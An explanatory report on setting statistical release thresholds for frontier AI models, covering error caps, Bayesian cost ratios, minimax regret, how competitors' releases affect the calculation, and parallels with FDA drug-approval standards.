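# When to release a frontier AI model: statistical thresholds when the cost of error depends on competitors

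## Release as a decision with two possible errors

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the limit of what developers can currently build. The company that trains one, often called a "lab", has to decide whether to release it by giving customers or the public access. The abilities that make a new model useful to a programmer or a biologist may also help someone break into a hospital's network or grow a pathogen, and the lab cannot know in advance how much harm will follow. Other labs are meanwhile training models of similar strength, and some may already have released theirs. People who study release decisions disagree about whether competitors' actions should affect a lab's decision. Some think a lab should demand the same assurance of safety whatever its competitors do. Others think the standard should depend on what competitors have released, or that a lab should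 tighten its own standard when the others tighten theirs.

Statistical decision theory, the branch of statistics that deals with acting on uncertain evidence, makes this disagreement precise. The simplest case is a lab with no competitors. Its model is either safe or unsafe, and the lab can either release it or withhold it. The lab makes an error if it releases an unsafe model (*false release*) or withholds one that is safe enough to release (*false withholding*).

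No model is free of risk, so "safe" needs a definition. In *Statistical inference for statistical decisions*, Manski (2019) divides the possible states of the world by which of two actions is better in each. Applied to release, this means a model is safe if a fully informed lab would release it and unsafe if the lab would withhold it. Which action is better depends on whether we count only the lab's losses or everyone's.

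This report uses the plain names "false release" and "false withholding" because the older statistical names for the two errors are used inconsistently. *Power Priors Based on Multiple Historical Studies for Binary Outcomes* (2017), on drug trials, uses "type I error" for wrongly approving an ineffective treatment, which corresponds to false release. In a factory example in Machete's *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026), a type I error is rejecting a good device, which corresponds to false withholding. Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls deploying an unsafe model a false negative.

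### What a lab has to go on

A lab's main evidence is the safety evaluation, a test of the model for dangerous abilities or harmful behaviour. Kaur describes a common form in which testers assemble prompts designed to draw out harmful answers and score the model's responses. They compare the scores with those of earlier models or with a set level, then publish the result as evidence that the model is safe enough to deploy. That result can be misleading because the evaluation tests only a sample.

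A safeguard is a measure that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as removing dangerous material from the training data or using a filter to block certain requests. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sorts safeguards by whether they act on the training data, the model, the system around it or the wider world. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence, found that safeguards against misuse had improved but remained fragile against sophisticated attacks, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update*. The release decision therefore concerns the model together with its safeguards, including the chance that somebody gets round them.

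A safety framework is a lab's published set of rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. A typical framework contains capability thresholds, which are levels of a dangerous ability at which the lab must add stronger safeguards. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, compares these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and describes their aim as keeping risk at an acceptable level. The December 2025 update lists twelve companies with a framework, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

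A *release threshold* is the highest probability that a model is unsafe at which a lab may still release it, and is distinct from a capability threshold. Frameworks can be vague about the release threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one under which safeguards are adequate once they reduce the increase in the likelihood of severe harm to "an acceptable level", with no number attached, and criticises the passage for leaving too much discretion at the moment of decision. Ziosi and colleagues place the choice of such criteria in the planning stage of risk management, before anyone has analysed the risk. At that stage, a lab needs a rule that turns any possible test result into a decision, and there are two classical ways to construct one.

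### Capping the probability of false release

Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, looked for "rules to govern our behaviour" that would not lead people astray too often in the long run. They had given up on the idea that a test could establish whether a particular hypothesis is true. They recalled Laplace's problem of how many votes in a court of judges should be needed to convict. They wrote that whether it is worse to convict an innocent man or to acquit a guilty one depends on the punishment, the danger from released criminals and current ethical views. Mathematics can show how to control the two risks, but the balance between them "must be left to the investigator".

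Their method treats the errors unequally. For release decisions, it starts with an *error cap*, a fixed upper limit on the probability that the lab releases a model if that model is unsafe. A lab could meet any cap by never releasing anything, so the goal is to find the rule that withholds the fewest safe models while still meeting the cap.

The answer depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable a test result is if the model is unsafe than if it is safe:

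$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{P(x \mid \text{unsafe})}{P(x \mid \text{safe})}$$

A likelihood ratio of 1 means that the result is equally probable from a safe or an unsafe model, and a ratio of 0.1 means that it is ten times as probable from a safe model. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best rule is to release whenever the ratio is below a constant *k*, set so that the probability of false release equals the cap.

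Each test result on which the lab agrees to release uses up some of the false-release probability that the cap permits, but also lets some safe models out. The results with the lowest likelihood ratios let out the most safe models for a given probability of false release. No other rule with the same probability of false release can therefore release more safe models than the likelihood-ratio rule. To see why, we can set aside the results on which both rules lead to release. The remaining release results under each rule are equally probable if the model is unsafe. But those under the likelihood-ratio rule all have ratios below *k*, while those under the other rule have ratios of *k* or more, so the first group is at least as probable as the second if the model is safe.

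Suppose now that a lab reduces its evaluation to a single danger score. Scores of safe models follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores of unsafe models have the same spread around a mean of 2. The likelihood ratio works out as

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{e^{-(x-2)^2/2}}{e^{-x^2/2}} = e^{2x-2}$$

and it rises steadily with the score, so the lemma reduces to something very simple: release every model that scores below a cutoff. Let the cap be 1%. One per cent of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below its mean, which puts the cutoff at 2 − 2.33, or about −0.33. About 63% of safe models score higher than that, and the lab withholds them.

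At this cutoff, even the average safe model, with a score of 0, fails. The test scores of safe and unsafe models overlap so much that a cutoff low enough to catch 99% of unsafe models also catches most safe ones. If unsafe models scored 3 on average instead of 2, the same cap would allow a cutoff of 0.67, and false withholding would fall to 25%.

The guarantee also covers only the kind of unsafe model the lab assumed when it set the cutoff. For a less obviously dangerous kind, with scores centred on 1.5, a cutoff of −0.33 gives a false release rate of 3.4%. The cutoff is less sensitive to assumptions about safe models. Neyman and Pearson found that, for normally distributed scores, a single cutoff is best against every alternative on the same side, so −0.33 would remain the best cutoff whether safe models averaged −1, 0 or 1.

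### Weighing the two costs

This calculation left out how bad an unsafe release would be. The statistician Abraham Wald built a general theory that starts with that quantity. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1949) uses a weight function, now called a *loss function*, to give the loss from each decision under each possible state of the world. In the simplest version, the loss is 1 for every wrong decision and 0 for every right one, but the theory allows any values. A statistical decision function, in Wald's sense, assigns an action to every possible set of data, and Wald judged such a function by its average loss over repeated samples.

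That average still has to be worked out separately for safe and for unsafe models, and a rule that does well for one may do badly for the other. The Bayesian way to combine them is to attach a probability to each state. The *prior* is the probability that the model is unsafe as the lab judges it before seeing the test result. The *posterior* is the same probability after the result. In terms of odds (the probability of unsafe divided by the probability of safe), Bayes's theorem reads

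$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \Lambda(x)$$

Write *p* for the posterior probability that the model is unsafe, $C_{FR}$ for the cost of false release and $C_{FW}$ for the cost of false withholding. If the lab releases, it makes an error with probability *p*, so its expected cost is $p\,C_{FR}$. If it withholds, its expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{FW}$. Releasing is the cheaper action when

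$$p\,C_{FR} < (1-p)\,C_{FW}$$

and solving for *p* gives the release threshold:

$$p < p^* = \frac{C_{FW}}{C_{FW} + C_{FR}}$$

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. It is one half if false release is as bad as false withholding, and 1/101, just under 1%, if false release is 100 times as bad. $C_{FR}$ is how much worse the outcome is for the world if the lab releases an unsafe model than if it withholds it, and $C_{FW}$ is how much worse the outcome is if the lab withholds a safe model than if it releases it. A competitor's conduct can change either cost.

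Take the same danger score, a prior of 20% and costs of 100 to 1. The prior odds are 1 to 4. A score of 1, halfway between the two means, has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the probability of unsafe at 20%. A score of 0 brings it down to 3.3%, which is still too high. A score of −1 brings it down to 0.46%, and the lab releases. To find the exact crossing point one can use the formula that Machete derives for a factory sorting good devices from faulty ones, where the best cutoff minimises the expected cost of the two kinds of mistake. In the notation used here, with a common standard deviation σ, means $\mu_s$ and $\mu_u$ for safe and unsafe models, and a prior π, it becomes

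$$c = \frac{\mu_s + \mu_u}{2} - \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu_u - \mu_s}\,\ln\!\left[\frac{\pi\, C_{FR}}{(1-\pi)\, C_{FW}}\right]$$

The midpoint is 1, the quantity in brackets is 25, and half its logarithm is 1.61, so the cutoff is about −0.61. Kaur derives an equivalent rule, in which the likelihood ratio must not exceed 1 divided by the product of the cost ratio and the prior odds. Here that limit is 0.04, which the likelihood ratio reaches at a score of −0.61. With this cutoff, the lab releases about 0.45% of unsafe models and withholds about 73% of safe ones.

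Some labs have more than two options, and extra options bring extra thresholds. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) considers a physician who can withhold treatment, treat at once or order another test first. Testing is worthwhile only when the probability of disease lies between two thresholds. A lab that can run further evaluations is in the same position. It may also be able to release the model to some people before others. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models early access for defenders, who use the new model to repair software before attackers can get the model. For the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its successor Mythos Preview, early access was the best choice in 95% of simulated cases. At some point the lab must still decide whether to release the model to the public, so the two-action problem remains central.

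### The cost judgement inside a cap

Both methods order test results by the likelihood ratio and differ only in where they put the cutoff. The difference is easy to misread because both calculations above involve a figure of about 1%. The 1% cap limits the probability that an unsafe model is released, whereas the 1% threshold limits the probability that a model is unsafe given its test result. Machete criticises a similar confusion in debates over scientific publishing, where people mistake the error rate of a test for the share of its positive findings that are false.

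With a 20% prior probability that a model is unsafe, the 1% cap means that about 0.67% of released models are unsafe. With a 50% prior, the same cap and cutoff give 2.6%. These are averages over all released models. With the 20% prior, a model that only just passes, with a score of −0.33, has a 1.7% probability of being unsafe. A lab that considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as withholding a safe one should not release that model.

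One can run this argument backwards. A lab that releases at a probability of 1.7% but no higher is behaving as though that were its threshold *p\**, and the formula then gives the cost ratio to which it has committed itself:

$$\frac{C_{FR}}{C_{FW}} = \frac{1-p^*}{p^*} \approx 57$$

So a 1% cap in this example implies that a false release is about 57 times as bad as a false withholding, whether or not anybody at the lab has made that judgement. The implied ratio depends on how many models like this one are unsafe. It is about 270 to 1 if 5% are unsafe, and about 14 to 1 if half are. A lab that keeps its cap at 1% while its models become more dangerous is therefore implicitly giving less weight to each unsafe release, relative to a false withholding.

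Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, makes the same criticism of medical trials. By convention, these allow a 5% chance of one error and a 10 to 20% chance of the other. The theory of hypothesis testing does not justify those figures or account for how much patients lose when an error occurs. The earlier paper by Manski gives a hypothetical example. Patients with a deadly cancer live one year on average with the existing treatment, and a new treatment will give them either four months or five years. A conventional test has a 5% chance of wrongly adopting the new treatment if it is worse, for an expected loss of 1/30 of a year, and a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting it if it is better, for an expected loss of 4/5 of a year. The stricter limit therefore protects against the smaller harm. For AI release, most people would expect the stricter limit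 to protect against the greater harm. But that does not determine how strict the limit should be, and 1% is no better justified than 5%.

Caps still have advantages. Machete doubts that it is practical to assign costs to errors in many real problems, and gives the example of a false conclusion about global warming, whose costs are intractable and differ from one decision to the next. The prior is no easier to estimate, because a lab that has just built the first model of a new kind has no record of how many such models turned out to be unsafe. A cap requires neither number. A lab can set one years ahead, and outsiders who know how the test performs on unsafe models can check whether the lab has kept to it, which partly addresses the worry about discretion at the moment of decision. These are good reasons to use a cap, but they don't support any particular one. Someone choosing between 1%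 and 0.1% still has little to go on except a view of the costs, however rough.

A lab that can estimate the loss from each error but not its prior can instead minimise its maximum regret, the approach Manski favours. Regret is the probability of an error multiplied by the loss if it occurs, and the lab chooses the cutoff with the smallest maximum regret across safe and unsafe models. With losses of 100 to 1, that cutoff is about −0.47, where the regrets for safe and unsafe models are equal. The table compares the three rules. Its last column gives the expected loss per model for a prior of 20%, with one false withholding as the unit.

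| Rule | Cutoff | False release | False withholding | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% cap | −0.33 | 1.00% | 63% | 0.70 |
| Minimax regret, costs 100 to 1 | −0.47 | 0.68% | 68% | 0.68 |
| Bayesian, costs 100 to 1, prior 20% | −0.61 | 0.45% | 73% | 0.67 |

The Bayesian rule has the lowest expected cost because it is designed to minimise it. But the margin is small, and a lab that never released a model would have an expected cost of only 0.80. None of the rules improves much on that, because the test is weak and the two errors have very unequal costs.

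A change in the costs makes far more difference than the choice of method. Suppose the cost of false release falls from 100 times that of false withholding to 10 times, perhaps because a rival's model already makes most of the same harm possible. The Bayesian threshold rises from 1% to 9%, and the cutoff rises from −0.61 to 0.54. The lab now releases 7% of unsafe models, sixteen times as many as before, and withholds only 29% of safe ones. Under a 1% cap, the cutoff would have stayed at −0.33 until someone changed the cap.

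## How a rival's model enters the calculation

A rival's model can make false release 10 times as bad as false withholding, instead of 100 times, only if most of the harm from the lab's own model would happen even without a release. This is sometimes plausible. Suppose the lab's model can find and exploit flaws in hospital software, and a rival already sells an equally capable model with weaker filters. A criminal who cannot get the lab's model will use the rival's. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues trace this reasoning through several labs' safety frameworks in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025). If a comparable, less protected model is available, strict safeguards on a lab's own model may do little to reduce total harm. The argument concerns marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a stated baseline, not absolute risk, the model's total risk without comparison to any other system.

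The effects of a rival's model can be added to the threshold calculation one step at a time. The figures below start from a cost of 1,000 for false release and 10 for false withholding, the same 100 to 1 ratio as before, which gives a threshold of 10/1,010, or 0.99%. All the numbers are illustrative, and whether a rival's release lowers the harm of one's own is an empirical question.

### Harm that would happen anyway

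Let *q* be the probability that a comparable but less protected rival model is available or soon will be. The *substitution share* for harm, *h*, is the fraction of the model's harm that rival models would produce anyway if they were available. Without a rival, an unsafe release costs the world the full $C_{FR}$. With one, it adds only $(1-h)\,C_{FR}$. The average over the two cases is

$$(1-q)\,C_{FR} + q(1-h)\,C_{FR} = (1-qh)\,C_{FR}$$

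If the rival is certain to release its model and 90% of the harm would happen anyway, the cost of false release falls from 1,000 to 100. The threshold rises to 10/110, or 9.1%, so the lab may release a model nine times as likely to be unsafe as it would have accepted before.

At *q* = 0.5 the cost is 550 and the threshold is only 1.8%, well below the midpoint of about 5% between the two extremes. The threshold is this low because there is still an even chance of no rival, in which case the lab is responsible for the full 1,000. That possibility contributes 500 of the 550. With these costs, the lab can release a model with a 5% probability of being unsafe only when *q* passes 0.9. A lab that is fairly sure a rival will release soon should therefore behave much more like a lab with no rival than like one whose rival has already released.

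"Soon" also needs a date, because a rival's model cannot replace harm that happens before its release. Suppose an unsafe release would cause harm evenly over two years, and the rival is certain to release in six months. A quarter of the harm then happens before the rival's release. If the rival's model would replace 90% of the rest, *h* is 67.5% and the threshold is 3.0% instead of 9.1%.

A rival's timing also affects staged release. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, early access for defenders works because it leaves attackers one model generation behind. The median early-access period for Mythos Preview was 12 rounds of the game. If a rival released an equally capable model to everyone in round 5, attackers would catch up, and the lab would lose most of its reason to keep restricting access.

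### Benefit that would arrive anyway

If criminals can use the rival's model, the hospital's programmers can too. Benefit therefore also has a substitution share, *b*, and the cost of withholding a safe model falls to $(1-qb)\,C_{FW}$. If the rival's model is certain to be available and both shares are 90%, false release costs 100 and false withholding costs 1, so the threshold is again 0.99% (1/101).

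The rival's model reduces both costs of error to a tenth of what they were, so the lab's decision matters less and the lab has less reason to pay for expensive evaluations. But the ratio of the two costs is unchanged, so the lab should require the same standard of safety as it would without a rival.

The two shares can easily differ. A rival model with strong safeguards might serve the programmers well and refuse to help the criminals. If it replaces 90% of the benefit and none of the harm, the threshold falls to 1/1,001, or 0.10%, which is ten times stricter than it would be without the rival. A crude model with no safeguards might have the opposite effect, because it could be good enough for break-ins but too unreliable for a hospital to use. So a lab that knows only that a rival has released a model of similar capability can't tell whether its own threshold should rise or fall.

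### The cost of falling behind

A lab that waits while others release may lose customers, staff and the revenue that would pay for its next model. The world may lose something as well, for example if the lab that waits is more careful than the lab that takes its place. This *positional cost*, written *K*, is separate from the benefit that users miss while the model is unavailable. It adds to the cost of false withholding, and because it arises only if there is a rival to fall behind, it enters with probability *q*. The complete threshold is

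$$p^*(q) = \frac{(1-qb)\,C_{FW} + qK}{(1-qb)\,C_{FW} + qK + (1-qh)\,C_{FR}}$$

If the rival would replace 90% of both the harm and the benefit, a positional cost of 10 raises the threshold from 0.99% to 11/111, or 9.9%.

| Situation | Cost of false release | Cost of false withholding | Release threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 1,000 | 10 | 0.99% |
| Rival certain, replaces 90% of harm | 100 | 10 | 9.1% |
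| Same, but rival only 50% likely | 550 | 10 | 1.8% |
| Rival certain, replaces 90% of harm and of benefit | 100 | 1 | 0.99% |
| Same, with a positional cost of 10 | 100 | 11 | 9.9% |
| Rival certain, replaces 90% of benefit only | 1,000 | 1 | 0.10% |

A rival can raise the threshold only if its model would replace a larger share of the harm than of the benefit, or if waiting carries a positional cost. The effect of a positional cost depends on how much substitution has already reduced the other terms. If the rival replaced nothing, a positional cost of 10 would only double the threshold, to 2.0%, because it would still be small next to a harm of 1,000.

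The formula counts the positional cost only when the lab withholds a safe model, but a lab arguably falls behind just as much when it withholds an unsafe one. Releasing the unsafe model would then avoid the positional cost, which reduces the net cost of false release from 100 to 90 and raises the threshold to 10.9%. The difference is small here, but it grows with *K*. If *K* exceeded 100, a fully informed decision-maker would release even a model that was certain to cause the harm, and by Manski's definition that model would no longer count as unsafe. To avoid this, "unsafe" here always means a model that the lab should withhold if it had no rivals.

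### What the change does to the test

How much a rival's model affects actual releases depends on the evaluation. If a rival is certain to release a model that replaces 90% of the harm, the cost ratio is 10 to 1. In the earlier example with danger scores, that ratio put the cutoff at 0.54, with 7.2% false release and 29% false withholding. If the same rival has an even chance of releasing, the cost ratio is 55 to 1 and the cutoff falls to −0.31, with 1.0% false release and 62% false withholding.

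If the rival is certain to release, each unsafe release by the lab adds only a tenth as much harm as before, but the lab makes sixteen times as many. The expected harm that the lab adds per unsafe model tested therefore rises from 4.5 to 7.2. A lab that loosens its threshold because a rival has made its releases less harmful should expect to do more harm in total. By the formula's standard, the looser threshold is still the right choice, because the gain from releasing more safe models is larger than the added harm.

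Wrongly counting on substitution by the rival's model adds nearly five times as much expected loss as wrongly ignoring it. The unit of loss is again one false withholding. If the lab adopts the looser cutoff and the rival's model replaces none of the harm, the lab's expected loss is 1.68 per model, compared with 0.67 under the correct cutoff and 0.80 if it had never released anything. If the lab keeps the stricter cutoff when 90% of the harm is replaceable, its expected loss is 0.59 instead of 0.38.

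### A rival's safety record

A lab can also learn about its own model from a rival's release. If the rival built a similar model by similar methods, and a year of public use has produced no serious harm, the lab has some reason to think its own model is safe too. This evidence lowers *p*, the probability that the lab's model is unsafe, but it doesn't move the release threshold *p\**, because the costs of the two errors haven't changed.

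The two effects are easy to confuse because they can change the test in the same way. Kaur's limit on the likelihood ratio depends only on the product of the cost ratio and the prior odds, so dividing either by ten raises the limit tenfold. In the running example, the limit rises from 0.04 to 0.4 and the cutoff from −0.61 to 0.54, whether the rival has made 90% of the harm replaceable or its clean record has cut the prior odds from 1 in 4 to 1 in 40.

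About 2.5% of the models the lab releases are unsafe in the first case, and about 0.26% in the second. An outsider who sees a lab relax its cutoff after a rival's release cannot tell from the cutoff which case applies. The lab would have to say whether it thinks its model is less dangerous or thinks the danger matters less.

A tenfold reduction in the odds also takes a lot of evidence. Kaur calculates that, if a safe model causes harm half as often as an unsafe one, it would take 458 independent trials without a harmful output when the unsafe model causes harm once in a hundred trials, and about 46,000 when it does so once in ten thousand. A popular model may be used that many times within hours, but a record without harm is informative only if somebody would have noticed the harm.

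The claim that a lab's model is probably safe because the rival's has proved harmless is hard for a lab to combine with the claim that any harm would have happened anyway through the rival's model. If the rival's model is harmless, criminals cannot use it as a substitute for an unsafe one, and *h* is close to zero. If the rival's model turns out to be dangerous and criminals are using it freely, more of the harm is replaceable, but a similar model is also more likely to be unsafe. If the discovery multiplies the prior odds by ten while substitution divides the cost of false release by ten, the cutoff does not change.

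### Whose losses count

The costs so far have been costs to society, but a lab's own losses can be quite different, most clearly in the case of positional cost. If a customer moves to a rival whose product is just as good, the lab loses revenue and the rival gains it, while society loses little or nothing. Suppose the positional cost of 10 consists entirely of revenue that moves to rivals in this way, and 90% of both harm and benefit is replaceable. Society's threshold is then 0.99%, while a lab that counts its lost revenue will use 9.9%. If the lab would also bear only a tenth of the harm it adds, through lawsuits or lost trust, for example, its private cost of false release drops from 100 to 10 and its threshold rises to 52%.

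Safeguards take money and time. Williams and colleagues suspect that the resulting competitive disadvantage is part of why labs compare themselves with their rivals, although none of the frameworks they examined says so. They also point out that high safety standards can help a lab commercially, since a trusted lab attracts customers and staff more easily, is better prepared for future regulation and has some protection for its reputation if something goes wrong. For such a lab, part of the positional cost disappears or even becomes a benefit.

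Private losses can also make a decision-maker too cautious. In *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) argue that the US Food and Drug Administration gives too much weight to errors of commission relative to errors of omission, and that its wish to avoid blame makes this worse. A lab could make the same mistake. If an attacker uses its model to shut down a hospital, the public will probably blame the lab even if the attacker could have used another model. Suppose 90% of the harm would happen anyway through a rival's model, but none of the benefit would. Society's threshold is then 9.1%, but a lab that expects full blame for whatever people do with its model will keep its threshold at 0.99%.

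Anyone who proposes a threshold that depends on competitors therefore has to specify whose positional cost it includes. If they argue that the world would be worse off if a careful lab fell behind, they have to explain what the world would lose, and the lab's revenue forecast does not show this.

### A precedent in drug approval

Drug regulators face a similar choice. The FDA's conventional standard allows a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug passes its trial. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) used real data to calculate the error rate that would minimise expected harm to patients for 25 of the most lethal diseases. The rate was 23.9 to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, roughly ten times the standard, and 1.2 to 1.5% for prostate cancer, which is stricter than the standard.

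Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in a working paper also called *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, set out the method. Approving an ineffective drug corresponds to false release, and they take its cost per patient to be the average severity of the side effects of medical treatment, which US health data put at 0.07 on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). Rejecting an effective drug corresponds to false withholding and costs each patient the severity of the disease. They estimate this by adding deaths to years lived with disability and dividing by the number of people who have the disease or died of it. Both costs grow in proportion to the number of patients. The authors then assume an even chance that the drug works, and choose the size of the trial and the cutoff together. Some of their results were:

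| Disease | Severity | Patients in each arm of the trial | Best rate of approving ineffective drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

The error rates in the last column are much lower than the release thresholds that produce them, because a trial with thousands of patients separates good drugs from bad ones well. For pancreatic cancer the threshold is 0.71/(0.71 + 0.07), so the regulator should approve a drug that has up to a 91% probability of being useless. For prostate cancer the threshold is about 42%.

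The best error rate depends heavily on the prior. If the chance that the drug works is 60% instead of 50%, the rate for pancreatic cancer rises from 27.9% to 51.2%, with the same costs. Learning from a rival's safety record can similarly change the prior for an AI model. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson, 2026) argues that treatment effects are generally small and that priors should reflect this, which would often mean more scepticism about a new drug.

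Montazerhodjat and Lo also include the cost of delaying an effective drug. Each additional patient per arm adds a delay cost equal to 0.004% of the total cost of rejecting the drug, which comes to about 4% for the pancreatic cancer trial. This affects how large the trial should be. It does not affect the cutoff, because once the trial is over, the delay has happened whichever way the regulator decides. Likewise, any competitive position a lab lost during testing is already gone, so *K* should include only what the lab would lose by withholding the model from now on.

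Existing treatments affect the analysis in two ways. Patients in the control arm get the current drug, if there is one, instead of a placebo, so the new drug has to be better than that drug. The severity figures also reflect current treatment. The working paper attributes the gap in severity between cirrhosis (0.49) and prostate cancer (0.05) to the lack of any effective treatment for cirrhosis. A good existing drug thus lowers the cost of rejecting a new one, while the cost of side effects stays at 0.07 for every disease. In the formula, *b* is high and *h* is zero. Competition from existing products makes the standard stricter, the opposite of the less protected rival's effect.

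*Drug Deals* (Corcoran, 2019) models competition between drugs more directly. Within each therapeutic class, a newly approved effective drug makes the old one obsolete. The condition for the best error rate divides the health benefit of an effective drug by $(1+\psi)^2$, but doesn't divide the harm from ineffective drugs. Here ψ is the rate at which effective drugs enter a class divided by the rate at which they would otherwise leave the market. If the two rates are equal, the benefit term shrinks to a quarter. The regulator should therefore be stricter when more drugs are in development for a disease. It should be less strict when there are more therapeutic classes, because a drug that works in a new way has less to compete with. By analogy, a model that can do something useful that no rival can do has a low *b*, however many rivals there are.

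The direction differs between medicine and AI because of who suffers the harm. A patient harmed by a new drug would otherwise have taken the old one, or nothing, and avoided the new drug's side effects. The victims of AI misuse are mostly people who never chose to use the model, and an attacker without access to it may harm them with another tool. Harms to the model's own users, such as those from bad medical advice, are closer to the drug case.

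The analogy to drug approval also fails because the FDA judges every company's drugs, sells none of its own, and can keep a competing drug off the market, whereas a lab judges its own model. The formula takes rivals' decisions as given, since *q* leaves out any reaction by rivals to the lab's rule. The evidence also differs. A drug trial mainly tests whether the benefit is real, while safety evaluations test for harm in a model whose usefulness is usually not in doubt, and the worst of that harm may be too rare to appear in any test. In the drug model, side effects grow in proportion to the number of users, but catastrophic harm from an AI model need not, because a single user may be enough to cause it.

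Even with decades of health data, the recommended error rate can depend on how costs are estimated. UCLA Anderson Review's *A Tool to Make FDA Drug Approval Practices Transparent* described a working paper, based on Corcoran's model, that recommended an error rate of 6.3% for HIV drugs and 2.3% for hypertension drugs. The published version, *Flexible Drug Approval Policies* (2022), recommends the reverse, a stricter standard than 2.5% for HIV and a looser one for hypertension. The working paper counted changes in drug companies' market value as a benefit to society, while the published version counts only life-years. This change may not fully explain the reversal, but a lab faces the same question about private and social losses when it estimates *K*.

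## The view that the threshold should ignore competitors

A lab that doubts its estimates of *q*, *h*, *b* and *K* could leave all four out of the calculation. It would fix a limit on the absolute risk from its own model and keep to that limit whatever its rivals release. Suppose the lab accepts a chance of 1 in 10,000 per year that its model causes a catastrophe. An unsafe model would cause one with a probability of 1% per year, and a safe model with a probability close to zero. The lab may then release if

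$$p \times 0.01 \le 0.0001$$

which gives a release threshold of 1%. For a more dangerous kind of model, with a 10% chance per year of causing a catastrophe if unsafe, the threshold would be 0.1%. A rival's release changes neither figure.

Ignoring competitors can be the more lenient policy, because the cost formula lowers the threshold when a rival with strong safeguards would replace mostly the model's benefits and little of its harm. But the dispute is mostly about rivals with weaker safeguards, and in those cases a fixed limit forbids releases that the formula would allow.

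The moral case for such a limit is that each lab is responsible for the harm its own model does. If an attacker uses a lab's model to shut down a hospital, the lab has helped to cause the deaths that follow, even if the attacker could have used another model. Anthropic (2023) took this position in a footnote to the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It wrote that the fact that other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

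A fixed limit also means the lab doesn't have to assess its rivals, which Williams and colleagues point out it may lack the information to do. Companies keep some of their safeguards confidential, for example. In the danger-score example, the loss from wrongly counting on a rival's model was nearly five times the loss from wrongly ignoring it, so a lab should be about 83% sure of the substitution before it picks the loose cutoff over the strict one. A lab that can rarely be that sure would rarely pick the loose cutoff anyway, so it loses little by not assessing its rivals.

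### Why the developer should not set the limit

Even a lab that could estimate everything relevant might set a bad threshold, because it would count its own gains but bear only part of the harm. This is a reason for someone outside the lab to set the threshold. Economists who study drug approval have worked out how an outsider could do so without knowing how good the product is.

Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, considers a developer with private information about a new product and a regulator who has to approve or reject it. The developer profits from approval even if the product is bad. An earlier draft, Tetenov's *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (2014), sets out the argument in full. The regulator first commits to a test and announces it. The developer then decides whether to pay for a trial. A developer who knows the product is bad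 will pay only if the chance of passing, multiplied by the profit from approval, covers the cost of the trial. The regulator can therefore keep all such developers away with an error cap:

$$P(\text{approve} \mid \text{bad product}) < \frac{\text{cost of the trial}}{\text{profit from approval}}$$

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a trial costs $10 million and 5% of ineffective drugs pass it. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective would lose $5 million on average by applying. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company can expect to earn $50 million, a gain of $40 million after paying for the trial, so it applies. If 20 ineffective drugs are tested for every effective one, and 80% of the effective ones pass, 56% of approved drugs are ineffective. Capping the false approval rate at 1%,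 which is the cost of the trial divided by the $1 billion value of approval, removes the incentive to apply. At a rate of 0.5%, the company would lose $5 million on average, so it doesn't apply.

This gives error caps a justification that Manski argued they lacked. Tetenov agrees that ordinary loss functions do not explain the usual test levels well. A 5% level would mean treating a false approval as 19 times as bad as a false rejection, and a 1% level as 99 times as bad. Tetenov instead explains the levels by the nearly unlimited supply of bad proposals. Anyone can think up thousands of worthless school reforms, and if submitting them is worthwhile, even a small error rate will let many through. The regulator needs no prior to use the cap, because the cap gives the best worst-case result. Bayesian regulators approach the same cap as they become more pessimistic about the pool of possible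 proposals.

The resulting cap can be quite loose, but it tightens as profits rise. Tetenov puts it at around 15% for an average Phase III trial, the large trial that normally precedes approval. Bates and colleagues assume a trial cost of $50 million. The FDA usually requires two successful trials, which a placebo would achieve with a probability of 0.0625%, so bluffing is profitable only if the drug would earn more than $80 billion. Under the loosest form of accelerated approval, where one success in two trials is enough, a placebo's chance is 4.94%, and bluffing is profitable from about $1 billion.

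Bates and colleagues worry about the looser standards that Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat recommend for deadly diseases, because the recommendation doesn't account for how looser standards change which drugs companies submit. If 27.8% of ineffective pancreatic cancer drugs could pass, a company could expect to profit from a $50 million trial of even an ineffective drug, provided the drug would earn more than about $180 million if approved.

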